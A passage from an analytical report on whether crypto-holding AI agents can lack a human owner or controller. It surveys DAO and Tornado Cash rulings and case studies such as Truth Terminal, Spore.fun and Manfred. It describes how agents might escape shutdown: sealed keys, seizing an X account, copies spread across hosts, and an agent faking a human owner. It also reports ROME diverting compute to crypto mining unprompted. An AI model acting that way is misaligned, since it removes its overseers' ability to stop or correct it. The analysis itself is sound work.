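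Tornado Cash is an imperfect precedent for AI agents. It is a small program that computers across the Ethereum network run, but running a large language model that way is impractical. One developer told Hu and colleagues that AI agents cannot run on a blockchain and that a TEE is the only workable solution. A TEE is part of a physical machine, whose owner expects payment and can disconnect it. Sanctions sharply reduced the money passing through even Tornado Cash, because intermediaries complied. Governments could put similar pressure on the businesses that an agent buys from.

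### Agents that outlive their owners

A developer may lose control of an agent without deciding to release it. Hu and Fangting describe agents whose owners have died or lost their keys, and agents owned by a DAO whose members have stopped participating. Nothing on the blockchain marks the change, so the agent keeps trading and paying its bills. With nobody checking its behaviour, it may drift over time towards whatever keeps it funded. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral", by analogy with domestic animals that establish populations in the wild.

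They also suggest that an agent that runs out of money is only frozen, since anyone could revive it decades later by adding funds to its wallet. That would work only if somebody had kept the program and its sealed key, and a hosting firm has little reason to keep them for a customer that has stopped paying.

A sealed key could also leave a dead owner's heirs with title to coins that only the program can move. Even with a court order confirming their ownership, they might be unable to spend the coins.

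*Agent Inheritance Protocol* is a work of speculative design about a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. Hu and Fangting invent ways to defeat the standard, with help from language models. In the last one, an agent hires people to pass identity checks, creates a false human owner and arranges to inherit itself. The scenario shows a weakness in any rule that relies on a named human owner, since the agent's paperwork would be in order, but it is not evidence that an agent could carry out the scheme.

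### What the authors have not solved

Qu and colleagues list four obstacles, one of which is that there is little evidence agents can earn enough to keep running over long periods. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, on which leading agents successfully completed about 2.5% of the work. That figure is from 2025, so it is a poor guide to what newer models can do.

Benchmarks also rarely measure income and costs together. An agent might spend $60 on failed attempts before completing a $50 job, and an ordinary test would count this as a success. Costs are hard to predict because elaborate agent software uses a lot of computing, but the price of computing is falling. One developer reported that its model cost about a dollar an hour to run.

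Reliability over long tasks is another obstacle, because agents build on their own earlier mistakes. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time, and its errors were independent and never corrected, it would complete 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. Mistakes with money can be permanent. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000, and the blockchain has no procedure for reversing such a payment.

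The last obstacle is self-modification. An agent that changes its own instructions or code may lose abilities. A bad update could disable the part of the agent that detects bad updates, with no human maintainer to fix it.

Qu and colleagues say that larger models alone will not remove these obstacles, which weakens their claim that the mechanisms for a level 4 agent already exist. Wallets and rented servers exist and work even if the agent using them is incompetent. But the earning and adapting loops require the agent to make good decisions for months, and the paper has the least evidence for that ability.

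Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, a 2026 essay that takes up their idea, makes a stronger claim. It suggests that the most advanced AI systems may already have all the necessary abilities, and describes the cost of computing as the only built-in limit on how far they could spread. The essay presents this as a judgement and reports no test of a complete system.

### Why anyone would build one

Qu and colleagues argue that developers have a reason to build a fully self-sovereign agent, even though someone who wants to profit from an agent would normally want to control it. They say many of the risks to a working agent come from platforms that suspend its account, limit its access or change their rules, so an agent that doesn't depend on any one platform is less likely to lose its income. This is a good reason to make an agent independent of platforms, but not of its developer, who could run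 copies on ten hosts and keep the keys to all of them.

Their other reply is that some people don't build things for profit. They compare self-sovereign agents to Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the GNU free-software project, which began as experiments. The Hyperdimensional essay describes its author's meetings with people, some of them well funded, who intend to release self-sovereign agents deliberately. Some see it as performance art, and others are convinced that software can't be dangerous. The essay doesn't name them, and they may never act on the plan, but only one capable group would need to.

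Interviews by Hu and colleagues suggest a commercial motive that answers the objection more directly. Customers may be more willing to trust an agent with their money if its developer cannot take it. One developer said this appeals to cryptocurrency investors because "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped", meaning that no insider could suddenly sell the agent's tokens and crash the price.

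A developer who wants this trust has to give up access to the money, but not necessarily the profit or the ability to switch the agent off. The same interviewee said somebody else had launched the coin associated with their team's agent. The team still controlled whether the agent kept running, and therefore considered itself legally responsible for whatever the agent did.

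## The case that a person always stands behind the software

Sceptics regard the team that could still switch off its agent, and therefore felt legally responsible for it, as typical. They think every AI agent that supposedly runs itself has someone in that position, even if that person stays out of sight. They argue on technical grounds that having a wallet doesn't make software independent of the people who run it. They also argue that software is legally property and cannot own anything, so whatever it holds normally belongs to someone.

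### What a wallet adds to an agent

The clearest version of the technical argument is in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group spread across several universities. The paper discusses five common misconceptions about AI and cryptocurrency, including the idea that an agent with a wallet is autonomous because it can earn, spend and "survive" on its own. Several of its authors work for blockchain companies, so they have no obvious reason to play down what cryptocurrency can do.

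They trace the mistake to the word "autonomous", which AI researchers and blockchain developers use differently. Intelligence autonomy is a system's ability to act on what it perceives and has learned, instead of following fixed rules. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown, which is close to what Hu and Rong call sovereignty. A smart contract that releases money on a fixed date can have a lot of execution autonomy and no intelligence, while a capable AI agent on a rented server has intelligence autonomy but little execution autonomy.

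A wallet automates transactions, so an agent can trade and pay without a person approving each one. It doesn't improve the agent's judgement or make its server harder to switch off. Allen and colleagues point out that software can also trade and pay through ordinary financial systems. The advantage of a blockchain is that it processes an agent's payments like anyone else's and makes them hard to block.

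That advantage probably explains some of the confusion. The payment network has execution autonomy, but an agent doesn't gain it by using the network. If the programmer in the translation example turned off the server, the blockchain would still record the wallet's balance and customers could still pay into it, but nothing would translate their documents or sign payments.

Human control is also common in practice. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) reports that most agents trading on blockchains have preset guardrails, such as spending limits and lists of approved actions. Allen and colleagues repeat a criticism that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". Both are good reasons to assume that people control a new "autonomous" agent until somebody shows otherwise. But they describe most projects, and the dispute is about whether exceptions are possible.

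### The warning about unstoppable agents

The IC3 survey also warns about "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down. Someone might release one deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary customers might escape its restricted environment and copy itself. Allen and colleagues worry that even an agent with a harmless purpose could do damage, because training doesn't fully capture what developers want. Gathering resources and avoiding being switched off may also help agents with very different goals, a tendency called instrumental convergence.

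This claim is compatible with calling the autonomy of wallets a misconception, because an agent could get execution autonomy from something other than its wallet, such as running copies on machines that belong to many different people. The agent could use its money to pay for the machines, but it would be hard to stop because its copies were spread across them. The paper describes the necessary abilities as emerging. It cites 2025 tests in which models managed many of the separate steps of replication but not the whole process, and it leaves how to detect and stop such agents to future research.

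The paper's argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the sceptics need. An agent's wallet is no evidence that people have lost control of the agent. But it doesn't follow that somebody must be in control, and the paper clearly treats it as possible that one day nobody will be. A sceptic who relies on the paper still has to identify, for each system, who can change the program or disconnect the machines.

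### What the law does with ownerless property

The legal argument rests on ownership, regardless of who can shut the software down. The copyright in a program normally belongs to its author or the author's employer, and the server belongs to a hosting firm. A vending machine doesn't own the coins it collects, and on this view the translation agent's coins likewise belong to the programmer, or to the company if the programmer arranged it that way. Bayern's zero-member company is consistent with this principle, since the company would hold title and the software would only make the company's decisions.

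In American common law, an owner abandons property by giving up possession of it with the intention of giving up ownership. Neglect alone isn't enough, so a programmer who ignores a wallet for two years still owns whatever they owned before. They may lose ownership if they publicly renounce every claim to the coins and destroy the only copy of the key held by a human.

Abandoned property doesn't usually stay ownerless, because the first person who takes possession of it and means to keep it becomes the new owner. Lost property still belongs to its owner, who never intended to part with it, but the finder has a better right to it than anyone else. In *Armory v. Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The court made the goldsmith pay because the boy, though not the owner, had a better claim to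 the jewel than the goldsmith did.

The state is last in line to own property. If somebody dies without a will or heirs, their property generally goes to the state. In the United Kingdom, a dissolved company's property passes to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, Latin for "ownerless goods". American states require banks and other businesses to hand over the money in accounts that have been inactive for a set period, often three to five years, although the original owner can usually still claim it.

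These rules make it difficult for an asset to remain without a legal owner for long, and they are the sceptics' best legal support. They work less well for coins that only a program can move. A finder can't take possession of the coins without the key, and the program can't own them because it isn't a person. No bank or other business holds the coins, so the state can't order one to hand them over. If the programmer's company were British and the registrar dissolved it, the Crown could have title to the coins without being able to spend them.

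### Ooki DAO

The closest court decisions concern DAOs and blockchain programs, whose defenders have also argued that there was only software to sue. From 2019, a company called bZeroX ran software on the Ethereum blockchain that let users bet with borrowed money on the relative prices of cryptocurrencies. Its administrator keys allowed it to change the code, pause trading and direct the funds held in the smart contracts. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on how to run the software. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the software beyond regulators' reach. The software kept running as before, and its fees went into the DAO's treasury.

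The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued Ooki DAO in 2022 for offering illegal trades and failing to check customers' identities, among other things. The law it relied on applies to any "person", which includes an association. According to Ifrah Law, the CFTC argued that people joined the association by voting their tokens to affect the DAO's decisions. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), a judge in the Northern District of California agreed that the DAO was an unincorporated association, and therefore a person that the CFTC could sue. The CFTC (2023) announced a penalty of $643,542 and permanent bans on trading and registration. The order also covered outside firms that hosted the DAO's website or registered its web address.

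This was a default judgment. Nobody appeared for the DAO, so the judge took the CFTC's properly stated allegations as true. Four outside groups argued that the DAO wasn't an association, so the court heard both sides of the legal question, but no one contested the facts. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the investment firm Grayscale, explained in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* that anyone who defended the DAO in court would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable.

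The DAO's absence from court was therefore poor evidence that nobody was behind it. Its members had a strong reason to stay away, and the judge had already written that a failure to appear would be a strategic decision. An AI agent's backers could stay silent for the same reason.

Customers also sued the DAO for negligence after they lost cryptocurrency in a phishing attack. Proskauer reports that in March 2023 another federal court in California let the case go ahead on the basis that the DAO was a general partnership. Partnership status could be worse for members than a fine against the DAO, because each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debt.

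### Lido DAO

In the Lido case, a company named Dolphin CL appeared in court on the side of the defendant, Lido DAO, and argued that Lido was a set of programs that no particular group owned or operated, so there was no legal entity to sue. Lido pools customers' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and puts it up as collateral for people who check transactions there. Customers get 90% of the rewards, and Lido and the checkers get 5% each. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's own tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued Lido DAO and four investment firms for selling unregistered securities.

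In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Chhabria wrote that Lido's alleged actions were those "of an entity run by people". Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to. The judge let the claims continue against three of the four investment firms as possible partners. He dismissed the claims against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint didn't adequately allege that it was a partner.

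The judge was deciding only whether the case could proceed, and so had to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint were true. The ruling left open whether the partnership consisted of the founders, the large investors, or everyone who held a token. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) reports that the case was still at an early stage in September 2025, when the court held that the defence had waited too long to ask for arbitration.

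Donoho also describes a contrary ruling, *Risley v. Universal Navigation*, from February 2025. The case concerned a decentralised exchange whose operator only developed the code that others used to trade. A federal appeals court held that the investors had not plausibly shown that the operator was a seller under the securities provision that Samuels relied on, so writing the software is not enough for every kind of liability.

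The Ooki and Lido decisions are good evidence that people can't escape the law by describing their business as software. They are less useful for a system with no voters, employees or shared treasury. A partnership also needs at least two people, so the translation agent's lone programmer couldn't have formed one. A court would need another basis, such as negligence, to hold the programmer responsible.

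### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is the hardest case for the sceptics because its developers gave up control of part of it. Users deposit a fixed amount of cryptocurrency into a pool, receive a kind of password, and later withdraw the same amount to a different address. In 2020 the developers held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could change, remove or control at least twenty of the smart contracts, including the pools. The project's DAO could vote on some optional features but not on the pools.

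The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. Six users sued. The sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreign national or country has an interest, so the central question was whether the unchangeable contracts were property. The trial court thought they were. According to the law firm BCLP's summary, the court found that the DAO had an interest in the contracts because they brought it revenue.

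The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett 2024), holding that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them. The definitions it relied on include the right to possess a thing, dispose of it and exclude other people from it (Morgan Lewis 2024). Ownership doesn't have to be absolute, but the court said it "at least requires some dominion" (quoted on the property-law blog Inverse Condemnation). No one could keep anyone out of the pools, and the court observed that even the sanctioned hackers were "not actually blocked from retrieving their assets" (quoted by the writer Molly White). The contracts also fell outside the Treasury's own definition of property, because everything on its list, from mortgages to merchandise, was something a person could own (Notice & Comment). The Treasury took Tornado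 Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025.

*Van Loon* contradicts the premise that software always belongs to someone, but the decision is narrow. The court was interpreting one word in a sanctions law, and its rulings bind federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It also distinguished the pools from Tornado Cash's other contracts, which people could still change.

The *Van Loon* ruling was only about the code. The money in the pools still belonged to somebody, normally the users who had deposited it and could withdraw it with their passwords. The case is therefore an example of a program without an owner, but an ownerless AI system would also need money that belonged to nobody.

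People could also profit from Tornado Cash after losing control of the pools. Many users withdrew through intermediaries called relayers, and a separate contract usually charged the relayer a fee that went to token holders who had registered to vote. Receiving a share of the income is good evidence that someone benefits from a system, but not that they can change it.

Giving up control did not protect the developers from prosecution either. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the founders. The IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025) describes the offence as a conspiracy to run an illegal payments business that handled over $1 billion of criminal funds. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the retrial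 on those charges will begin on 26 April 2027. As of August 2026 the judge had not ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal, so the conviction might not stand.

### Being liable and being able to stop it

Most of these rulings concern who is legally responsible for a system, not who could have controlled or stopped it. When the jury convicted Storm, nobody had been able to alter the pools for about five years. Allen and colleagues explain that prosecutors in such cases base their argument on the work of maintaining a service rather than on the writing of unchangeable code. A court could order Storm to stop that work but could not make him change the pools.

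A DAO's members might be liable and still have very little individual control. Suppose 5,000 people hold equal votes in a DAO and a court treats all of them as partners. Any one of them might have to pay an entire judgment, yet none could pause the software without persuading thousands of others. Together they could stop it, so the system would still have owners. By contrast, a hosting firm can disconnect an agent in minutes but may not be liable for anything the agent did.

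A developer who expects to be sued if something goes wrong has a reason to keep an off switch and use it. But they may instead decide it is safer to give up control publicly and permanently, so that nobody can call them the operator. The CFTC accused Ooki's founders of something similar, and giving up control is an advantage in sanctions cases under the Fifth Circuit's ruling. The net effect of liability on AI developers is hard to predict.

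Finding the responsible person later also doesn't undo the harm. A conventional platform can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, but Allen and colleagues note that on decentralised infrastructure nobody may be able to do either. Authorities may also fail to find anyone liable. American financial regulation applies mainly where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and an agent that pays only other agents might never need to do that. If no human directs the agent's transactions, Allen and colleagues think it unclear whom the authorities could pursue. Wu argues that existing rules can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys, but considers anonymous developers who use decentralised infrastructure an unsolved problem.

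### Which kinds of ownerlessness remain possible

The sceptical case is strongest against the claim that an AI system's assets have no legal owner. The software can't own them, and the law provides several ways to identify someone who can. There may be exceptions, such as abandoned coins that no one can take possession of. The DAO rulings also don't settle what would happen to a zero-member LLC, because neither Ooki nor Lido was a registered company holding assets in its own name.

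Sceptics accept the claim that nobody can find the owner, since a hidden owner is still an owner. The Ooki case makes a hidden owner more plausible by showing why people would hide, but it can't establish that a particular agent has one.

If the owner has died or abandoned the property, the law can usually assign it to a new owner, whether an heir, a finder or the state. But the law can't provide the private key, so the new owner could have legal title to the assets without being able to control them.

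The claim that the owner has lost control largely holds. The developers of Tornado Cash deliberately gave up control of its smart-contract pools, and a federal appeals court accepted that nobody could take it back. It is therefore too strong to say that a person always stands behind software. That may still be true of AI agents because, unlike the pools, they need particular machines that somebody can disconnect.

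## Who really controlled the AI agents said to own money

Promoters and journalists have described several AI agents as owning money, running a company or supporting themselves. A person gave each of these agents its first instructions, and there is no good evidence that people lost the power to stop any of them. The cases differ more in who could spend the money. Developers' technical notes and interviews are often the best evidence on this, and they sometimes contradict their projects' publicity.

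The four questions from the translation example apply to each case: who supplied the first money and instructions, who can sign payments, who receives the profit, and who can change or stop the system.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a chatbot with an account on X. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it by training an open-weight Llama model on conversations with a version of Claude. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen offered it a grant. According to the Daily Dot, the bot asked for a better processor, money to train its model, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin.

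That October an anonymous developer launched GOAT, a meme coin inspired by the bot's posts. GOAT's price rose quickly, and IQ.wiki valued Truth Terminal's holdings, which included 1.93 million GOAT, at more than $832,000. In *Truth Terminal*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) called the bot "an autonomous chatbot", and others called it the first AI millionaire. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) says the bot issued GOAT itself, but *Sovereign Agents*, also by Hu and Rong, credits the bot's supporters.

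Ayrey said publicly, "The wallet of truth_terminal is managed by me". Arkham (2024), a firm that analyses blockchain records, described the bot as creating a wallet and replying with the address. But a chatbot can post an address without having the key. The Daily Dot could not tell whether the bot used the wallet, and reported that whoever controlled the wallet had moved most of the bitcoin through a series of others.

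Ayrey also influenced what the bot published. CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* introduces Ayrey as the "human operator", and in it Ayrey describes selecting among branches of the model's output and steering it towards novelty. Ayrey was in a better position to know than Arkham, which describes the bot as tweeting freely.

People made the larger financial decisions, as the sale of another meme coin, Fartcoin, shows. In January 2025 Ayrey and a financial committee discussed how to manage the wallet without disturbing the market, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. They accepted an anonymous private offer for some of the Fartcoin and used the proceeds to buy more GOAT.

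CoinGape reported that an unnamed large holder had swapped 902,374 Fartcoin, worth $1.2 million, for 3.07 million GOAT. Together with the 1.93 million GOAT that Truth Terminal already had, that makes five million, or 0.5% of the billion in existence. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* gives the same share for the bot's holdings, so the unnamed holder's wallet was probably Truth Terminal's. Someone who saw only the ledger could have thought the bot made the swap itself.

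According to IQ.wiki, existing law treated Truth Terminal's growing assets as the personal property of its creator, Ayrey. He responded by setting up a foundation to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property, with a council of people to serve as its "agents, advocates, and training data". He called this a short-term solution and said he eventually aimed to make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. It may protect the bot from Ayrey's creditors or changes of mind, but the foundation is still run by people.

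### tee_hee_he

The makers of tee_hee_he wanted to rule out the kind of human involvement that Truth Terminal had. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* points out that a developer who promises not to interfere still knows the password, and nobody can verify that they have forgotten it. The makers planned to give their agent an X account and an Ethereum wallet whose password and private key no person had seen.

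The sealed program could generate the wallet's key itself, but the X account was harder to hand over because a person had to open it and X lets people reset their passwords. The makers gave the program the login details for an email account and the X account. It changed both passwords, removed any phone number or connected app that could let someone back in, and ended all other sessions. It then produced an attestation containing the X account's name as evidence of the takeover.

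Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates the launch to 29 October 2024 and says that outsiders can confirm the agent runs without interference from anyone, "including its creators". Phala helps develop the TEE software that the agent used, so it had an interest in this claim. The makers, however, said that after seven days the program would reveal the account's login details to a human administrator, who could take the account back or give it to another AI. Nous Research mentions releasing only the account credentials, so the wallet's key may have stayed sealed.

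The makers could also stop the agent at any time by cutting the power to the one machine it ran on. Its language model ran outside the TEE. The agent sent its requests through OpenRouter, and the makers relied on that company to run the model faithfully. The agent also depended on other outside services. According to Phala, its setup file contained access keys for them, which would normally belong to somebody's account.

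Half an hour after the makers announced the agent, somebody created a meme coin called TEE, whose nominal value soon reached $45 million. Phala says the attestation makes it easy to verify that the agent had no link to the coin. The attestation can show that the agent's program did not issue the coin, but not whether the people who built the agent issued or bought it. Nous Research says the experiment had no connection with any token.

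Nous Research argues that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend". This describes factual control rather than legal title. Among these agents, the evidence for such control is strongest for tee_hee_he, at least for its first week. The experiment did not test whether tee_hee_he could support itself, because the agent posted on X every half hour and had nothing to sell.

### Spore.fun

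Spore.fun applied the same sealed-key technique to agents that were supposed to fund themselves and reproduce. Marvin Tong and the Phala team launched it on 25 December 2024 under the rule that "AI must be created only by AI". Each agent issued a meme coin, promoted it on X and used the money to rent computing on Phala's network. If the coin's fully diluted valuation reached $500,000, the agent could create children. This valuation is the coin's price multiplied by the maximum number of coins that could ever exist, so a few enthusiastic buyers can make it large. An agent that did not reach the target within a set period, such as 14 days, would shut itself down.

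Phala advertises agents that "evolve without human intervention". Hu and Rong tested this claim by following the project from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced transactions on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the core developers.

The reproduction rule worked whenever an agent met the target. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one members. But by 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants had stopped running, so copying had not made the system harder to end. Only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet and a coin with a market value of $1.1 million.

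Outside traders known as "snipers", some of them automated, caused much of the trouble. They watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up a child's coins as soon as they appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers. The developers wrote a patch that spread the launch over seven candidate coins, but genuine buyers complained that this was unfair. A later patch abandoned any launch that looked suspicious and announced the coin's address only when early buying seemed normal. Hu and Rong call such interventions crucial to the survival of later generations, which is hard to reconcile with Phala's advertising.

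People also helped shape the agents' children. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) reports that holders of a parent's coin voted on its children's characteristics and purpose. When a developer proposed adding "community DNA" to the next generation, Adam posted that it wanted no such features, while Eve welcomed them. The two had identical code, and Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the conversations each had stored in memory and the randomness of language models, not to intention. Adam's refusal is therefore weak evidence of independence. Other users could also influence that memory, and some made an agent repeat an insult by sending it the same phrase many times.

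Hu and Rong give conflicting accounts of who could stop the agents. The 2025 study says that the developers could terminate any agent at will with a "kill switch". *Sovereign Agents* says that even the deployer cannot unilaterally control or terminate an agent once it is running. The earlier account is more credible because it draws on interviews with the developers and describes the changes they made, while the later paper mentions the project only briefly, as an example. X could also have suspended an agent's account, cutting off its main way of finding buyers.

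The money is harder to trace. Each agent paid for its computing with its coins, so some of its income went to the network whose team had created the project. Speculators could also make or lose money on the coins. Chaffer and colleagues write that when an agent died, its remaining assets went to its parent, while Hu and Rong write that they went to a communal treasury. In either case, people had written the inheritance rule, and it isn't clear who would legally own the assets if someone challenged the rule in court.

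### Conway's Automaton

Conway's Automaton resembles the self-sovereign agent that Qu and colleagues describe. Sigil Wen's company, Conway Research, released it as open-source software in February 2026, and Wen presented it as an AI that earns its own existence and replicates without a human. The program creates a wallet when it first runs, pays for servers and language models in stablecoins, and stops if it runs out of money. A successful automaton can create a child automaton by paying for a new server, sending money to the child's wallet and writing its first instructions.

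The first automaton in each family has a human founder, who installs the program, writes its opening instructions and puts in the starting money. By default, the wallet's key is stored in an ordinary file, as in the translation example. Conway Research also sells the servers that the program is designed to use, so it can earn money from an automaton that never makes a profit. It can also refuse to serve any automaton, including a profitable one.

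The published code is good evidence of what the program is meant to do, but it doesn't establish that any automaton has covered its costs for long, or that a founder has given up access to one that did.

### Lobstar Wilde

Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, set up the agent Lobstar Wilde in February 2026 with about $50,000 in cryptocurrency and the goal of turning it into $1 million. A few days later, a stranger on X asked the agent for a small sum, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus. The request led to the mistaken $450,000 transfer that Marino and Juels describe. The recipient sold the tokens for only around $40,000 because there were too few buyers at the quoted price.

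Pash said the agent had crashed and, after a restart, no longer had any record of the large holding. If this is true, the agent could sign payments without a person approving them. The loss gives Pash's account some support, since few people would deliberately give away that much money. But the story also brought the agent a lot of attention, and a publicity stunt would have produced the same entry on the blockchain.

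Whatever the explanation, Pash had supplied the money and the goal and could restart the software.

### Manfred

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a company that provides financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed an Ohio-registered company, Aineko LLC, "without any direct instruction", in the words of JBizNews. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), Manfred also applied to the Internal Revenue Service for an employer identification number (EIN), opened an insured bank account in the company's name, and set up a wallet for more than 30 cryptocurrencies. Manfred was due to begin trading by the end of the month.

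These reports rest largely on ClawBank's own statements. Its founder, Justice Conder, told the news site CoinDesk by email that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had done this before. ClawBank had just begun offering to form companies for other customers' agents, so the announcement also promoted that service.

The Ohio registration is evidence that the company exists, but not that it has no human owner. The IRS requires the application for an identification number to name a "responsible party", who must be a living person unless the applicant is a government body, so the form either named a person or was inaccurate. American anti-money-laundering law also required the bank to collect identifying information. Even if a program typed a person's details into both forms, the company would still involve that person.

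Accounts of the filing also differ. Claw Times says that no human told Manfred what to do at any step. Rentier Digital says that "Conder filled a form", and that the agent then sent a request to ClawBank's software, which automates company formation. Both could be partly right if Conder supplied the details in advance. BlockEden.xyz describes a bank account in the LLC's name, but JBizNews reports that Manfred's manifesto mentioned a bank account before the LLC existed. Any earlier account must have been in another name.

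ClawBank's software can form an LLC in any American state, according to Rentier Digital. Manfred's LLC was in Ohio, where Conder's own firm, Fraction Software LLC, is based. This is only weak evidence that Conder was involved in choosing the state, but it fits the ordinary explanation that a local business owner set up another local company.

Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had said in March 2026 that AI agents could not open bank accounts because they failed identity checks. Manfred's case is consistent with this, because the reported account was in the company's name. To show that Manfred's company had no owner, ClawBank would have to produce something like Bayern's zero-member operating agreement, and evidence that Conder and ClawBank could no longer direct the agent or close its accounts.

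### Taking resources without permission

In one incident, an AI agent appears to have sought resources without being told to. Researchers linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, were training an agent called ROME when a firewall reported suspicious activity on their servers. They found that the agent had diverted some of the computing power set aside for its training to mining cryptocurrency, which was not part of any task it had been given.

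The incident is better evidence of unprompted behaviour than anything Truth Terminal or Manfred did, partly because the researchers had no obvious reason to advertise it. It is poor evidence of ownership, because the researchers described a misuse of their computers rather than a wallet that the agent held and spent from. They noticed the activity, investigated it and tightened their controls. The agent had no more right to the computing power than a person who secretly mined coins on an employer's computers would have.

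### An agent tied to its own key

A newer experiment concerns identity more than income. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built an agent whose neural network is calculated from its private key. The network has 416 adjustable numbers, or weights, compared with billions in a large language model. At every step, Solana's test network checked a mathematical proof that the agent was still using the same weights, and it rejected an agent with substituted ones. In another test, the system charged the agent's account for each step, and the agent could continue only while it had a balance.

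The agent ran for 2.36 days, and the host computer had to resume it twice. The method makes it hard for an operator to secretly replace the agent's network, which was also one of the aims of tee_hee_he. But Suzuki writes that keeping the agent on a single host does not prevent the operator "from halting or seizing the agent". Coins on Solana's test network have no market value, so this agent did not own money in the ordinary sense either.

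### The answers compared

| Case | First money and instructions | Who can sign payments | Who receives the profit | Who can change or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey's instructions; Andreessen's gift | Ayrey at first, later the foundation | Legally Ayrey at first, later the foundation | Ayrey and the foundation |
| tee_hee_he | Its makers | The sealed program | No business income | Its makers, by cutting the power |
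| Spore.fun | Phala's team and coin buyers | The sealed agents | Disputed; some income paid for Phala's computing | The developers, through patches and a kill switch |
| Conway's Automaton | Whoever installs it | The program and anyone who copies its key | Depends on the founder | The founder and the server company |
| Lobstar Wilde | Pash | The agent, and probably Pash | Probably Pash | Pash |
| Manfred | Conder and ClawBank | Not established | Aineko LLC's members, whoever they are | Probably ClawBank; the bank can freeze the account |
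| ROME | Its researchers | No known wallet | No known profit | Its researchers |
| Suzuki's agent | Suzuki | The program, on a machine Suzuki controls | No real money | Suzuki |

The original Spore.fun agent comes closest to having no human owner. It had money, a sealed key and a way to pay for its own computing, and it had produced child agents without a person approving each one. The evidence that tee_hee_he had exclusive control is clearer, but that agent had no income, and its makers planned from the start to recover its X account.

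Spore.fun still falls well short of the strict definition. Its developers could change or terminate the agents, and had already stepped in to keep the family of agents from dying out. Even if the developers had permanently given up those powers, each agent would have needed a host to keep its machine running and X to keep its account open. It also needed people to keep buying a meme coin, a much less dependable source of income than selling translations.

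## Whether an AI system can earn enough to pay for itself

Even a steady business would keep an agent running only if the income covered the costs. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when, over some period such as a day or a week:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

Inference cost is what the agent pays to run the language model. Failed attempts are a separate item because the agent pays for the model and its tools even when the result is useless. Expected revenue is an average, so an agent can meet the condition over a year and still run out of money partway through.

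### A budget for the translation agent

Suppose the translation agent spends $24 a day on its language model, $5 on tools, $3 on its server, $1 on transaction fees and $7 on failed attempts. To cover this $40 total, it must sell eight translations a day at $5 per document. The table shows how the total changes if the model's price halves or if failures triple, assuming that $6 of the $7 spent on failed attempts goes to the language model.

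| Daily cost | Starting case | Model price halves | Failures triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | $24 | $12 | $24 |
| Tools | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Hosting | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| Transaction fees | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Failed attempts | $7 | $4 | $21 |
| **Total** | **$40** | **$25** | **$54** |

With nine customers a day, the agent takes in $45. After expenses, it has $5 left in the starting case and $20 if the model's price halves, but it loses $9 a day if failures triple. The extra failures would probably also reduce its income. If two of the nine customers got refunds, the loss would grow to $19 a day.

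Model prices have been falling. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model, released in September 2026, at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. (Tokens here are the fragments of text that model companies charge for, not cryptocurrency.) The model's successor costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A translation agent that switched to the successor and used the same number of tokens would need $34 a day instead of $40.

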